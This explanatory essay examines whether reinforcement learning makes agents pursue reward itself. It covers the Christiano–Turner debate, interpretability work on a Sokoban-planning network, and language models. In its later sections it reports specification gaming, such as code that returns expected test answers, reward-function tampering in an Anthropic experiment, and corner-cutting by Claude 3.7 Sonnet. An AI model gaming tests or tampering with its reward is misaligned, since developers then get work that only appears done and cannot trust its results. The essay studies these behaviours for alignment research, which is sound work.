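Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave a reason to expect that a policy that learns to plan would aim at reward. Replying to Turner's essay, he argued that once a system understands the world well, a rule like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform "try to complete the task". Real reward signals do not match the task perfectly, so the two rules sometimes recommend different actions, and the first rule then gets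 more reward. He would usually expect gradient descent to select that rule over time.

Turner answered that this explains why a reward-seeking rule would do well but not how training would produce one. An agent that learns to leave a maze has to tell exits from walls to choose the right move. It has no comparable need to represent the place in a computer's memory where its reward is stored.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose that on each task a network follows one of two rules. "Complete the task" earns 0.95 on average, because the checker is sometimes wrong, and "predict the checker" earns 1. As in the button example, the network holds one adjustable score per rule and learns by REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1. If p is the probability that it follows the checker rule, the average change in that rule's score is

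$$0.1 \times p(1-p) \times (1 - 0.95)$$

If p starts at 1%, it takes about 11,000 average updates to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes about 1 million, and if it starts at zero, it stays there. On these assumptions, Christiano is right about the direction of training, but training cannot strengthen a rule the network never uses, as Turner argues. But real networks do not store their rules separately, so updates to other behaviour could also build a rule about the checker.

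Christiano also argued that an agent that explored incompletely would learn the task instead of reward only if the two coincided perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes replied that the result was hard to predict. If reward and task completion are strongly correlated in the first examples, the agent might come to value either or both.

Turner also described an agent trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry. It then faces a maze that leads to a blueberry worth 100. He argued that if the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it seeks, it can stay out of the maze and keep seeking raspberries. A commenter objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the larger reward and would go for it. Another replied that a learned value function might still steer the agent towards raspberries. To settle such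 disagreements, researchers need to look inside a network that has learned to plan.

### A network that learned to solve Sokoban

In Sokoban, one of the tasks in the MuZero experiments, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes. The network received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off one, and −0.01 for every step.

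The network, called DRC, has no world model and no search procedure. Its three layers have memory and process the board three times before each move. Separate outputs give the policy and the critic's estimate of return. Training used an actor-critic method similar to PPO.

Guez and colleagues compared DRC with other networks, some with a planning method built in. The table shows the share of new levels each network solved after a billion training steps.

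| Network | Planning structure | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future steps | 84% |
| ATreeC | Resembles a search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Resembles value iteration | 56% |

I2A's designers had reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training. DRC had trained on four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5% more of them, which a purely reactive network should not do because the board had not changed.

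This evidence is all behavioural because Guez and colleagues proposed to recognize planning by its effects, namely wide generalization, efficient learning and good use of extra time. A large collection of learned shortcuts might produce some of the same effects.

### Finding the plan and editing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC network. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square.

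Both probes did far better than probes that were given only the board. On many boards, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate while the agent stood still, as one would expect if it was improving a plan.

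A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the stored numbers. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. A probe has learned 32 weights for each prediction. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the stored numbers at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

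| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often in some columns, and their results varied widely between probes. But the gap is still large enough to show that the agent acts on the information the probes detected.

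In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on harder, standard levels. Edits based on their box probe changed the agent's moves as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if a case counted as a success when at least one alternative direction worked without obviously ruining the level. Edits based on the agent probe did much worse, at 7.1% and 20.7%, so on these levels the plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

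They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1 in their version of the game. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and making it stay idle for the first six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent gives up a little reward and gains time to find a solution. It didn't necessarily calculate this tradeoff, because training updates would strengthen circling if episodes that included it tended to end better.

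### Boxes, targets and reward

The probes that steered the network represent movements of the agent and the boxes, not reward. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a representation of how good each plan was but did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, revised that account after examining all 96 channels in which the network stores information about the board. It found that 59 of them hold the plan. In one of these channels, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the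 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The researchers could then follow the planning in the network's weights. Some weights start short paths beside boxes and targets, and others extend each path one square at a time. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. When two paths for the same box compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same structure.

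Taufeeque and colleagues think these numbers work somewhat like Q-values. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the highest one. But training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, and the numbers do not reflect that penalty. The network usually finds the shorter route only because a short path needs fewer extensions to connect a box to a target.

To demonstrate this, the researchers placed two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7. Each had two squares left. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although the six extra steps would reduce the reward by 0.6. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. A planner that compared returns would have chosen the shorter path both times.

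DRC's critic output estimates return. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic mostly counts the active squares in the plan. If so, the estimate depends on the plan, not the other way around. Removing the critic output after training would not change the agent's moves, because they come from the policy output.

The revaluation test leads to a similar conclusion. If a designer began to reward pushing boxes onto plain floor, the network would keep pushing them onto targets, because its input includes the board but not the rewards. If the designer moved a target on the screen, the network would make a new plan. Its planning responds to the visible features that accompanied reward in training.

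Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. The term is reasonable here if it requires only competing paths and a way to choose between them. The Sokoban result supports Gwern and Turner on different points of their disagreement. A policy-gradient method produced a planner, as Gwern said it could, and the planner works towards getting boxes onto targets, which fits Turner's prediction.

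Sokoban offers almost no way to earn reward other than by solving the puzzle, so it hardly tests whether a planner would choose reward over the task. Path length is the exception, and the researchers had to write an artificial state into the network's memory to separate it from reward. The network also has only about 1.3 million weights and no way of learning that reward exists.

### Language models know about reward beforehand

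A language model, in contrast, has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning and AI systems that seek reward before its own reinforcement learning begins. In the calculation with two rules, its probability of following the rule about the checker therefore need not start near zero.

Turner accepted this point in 2025. In 2022 he had argued that reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become a system's main goal, and that the system would not yet have learned about reward by then. He noted at the time that he had not analysed what pretraining would change. He no longer endorses the argument. A pretrained model can already reason about reward, and by his own theory training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to rewarded answers.

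He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, for two further reasons. First, models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AI systems. Second, he thinks a developer could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a language model to prioritize reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

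### Gaming the task and optimizing reward

Turner says the term "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours in language models. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as a program that returns the expected test answers without calculating them. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by changing how the reward is computed. According to Turner, what people have observed is almost purely specification gaming, though many took the frequent reports of reward hacking as evidence against him. He names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, as the worst corner-cutter he had used.

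The distinction is useful, but the definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target* does not make it very clear. A model that writes the expected answers into its program gets reward without finishing the task. If it reliably preferred this to writing a correct program that earned nothing, it would seem to fit the definition.

Turner's 2025 test is stricter. It requires a published result in which a system that can either get more reward or finish the task, but not both, chooses the reward in more than 70% of cases, across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Unintended ways of completing the task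 do not count.

He also predicts where such behaviour would come from. The result would also have to hold for a model that had never read about AI, survive the removal of stereotypes about badly behaved AI, or be traced by a credible analysis to reinforcement learning alone. This condition separates a goal that training created from a role the model learned from text, although both could be equally harmful in use.

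Requiring the model to influence the reward signal makes the test easier to judge, but a model that planned every answer around its expected reward and never interfered with the signal would not meet Turner's test. He says that reward optimization includes choosing ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and that we do not know how to test for this reliably. A failure to find tampering would therefore support only part of his prediction.

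Turner's main evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. He counts 8 modifications in about 33,000 trials. The exact count hardly affects his point, since even 50 would be about 0.15%. The low rate fits his prediction that models do not care about their reward signal. However, a model that cared about reward could also behave this way if it had learned to avoid forbidden actions or did not expect the change to benefit it.

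### Why a mention of reward does not settle the motive

Models that reason in words sometimes write that they want a high reward. Suppose a model writes "To get a higher reward, I should handle the empty list", and then does so. Turner lists four explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in the text it has read, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward as an end. His 2022 prediction concerned only the last of these.

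The original version of GRPO reinforces every token of a successful answer equally. If a model mentions the grader in an answer that passes, the update makes that mention more likely, whether or not it affected the solution. Such mentions could therefore become common in a model's reasoning without revealing why it acts. A model could also choose its actions by expected reward without writing about it.

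Behaviour is more informative if an experimenter varies what reward depends on. Suppose a model has to write a function, and faulty tests reject the correct function but accept a particular wrong one. The reward depends on the tests in one version and on a careful reviewer who ignores them in another. The model knows how the grading works in each version.

| What the model aims at | Sound tests set the reward | Faulty tests set the reward | Tests are faulty, but a reviewer sets the reward |
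|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | Correct function | Correct function | Correct function |
| Passing the tests | Correct function | Wrong function | Wrong function |
| Getting reward | Correct function | Wrong function | Correct function |

With sound tests, all three aims lead to the same choice. Faulty tests alone cannot distinguish a model that aims to pass them from one that aims for reward, and many reports of specification gaming describe this situation. Both faulty versions are needed to distinguish all three aims. But a model that made the choices in the last row might still pursue reward only as a means to something else.

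If the experimenter states the scoring rule in the prompt, a model trained to follow instructions may treat the rule as a description of what the user wants and change its answer without pursuing reward. The experimenter would do better to let the model work out the grading from earlier results, as Gwern's recurrent network did.
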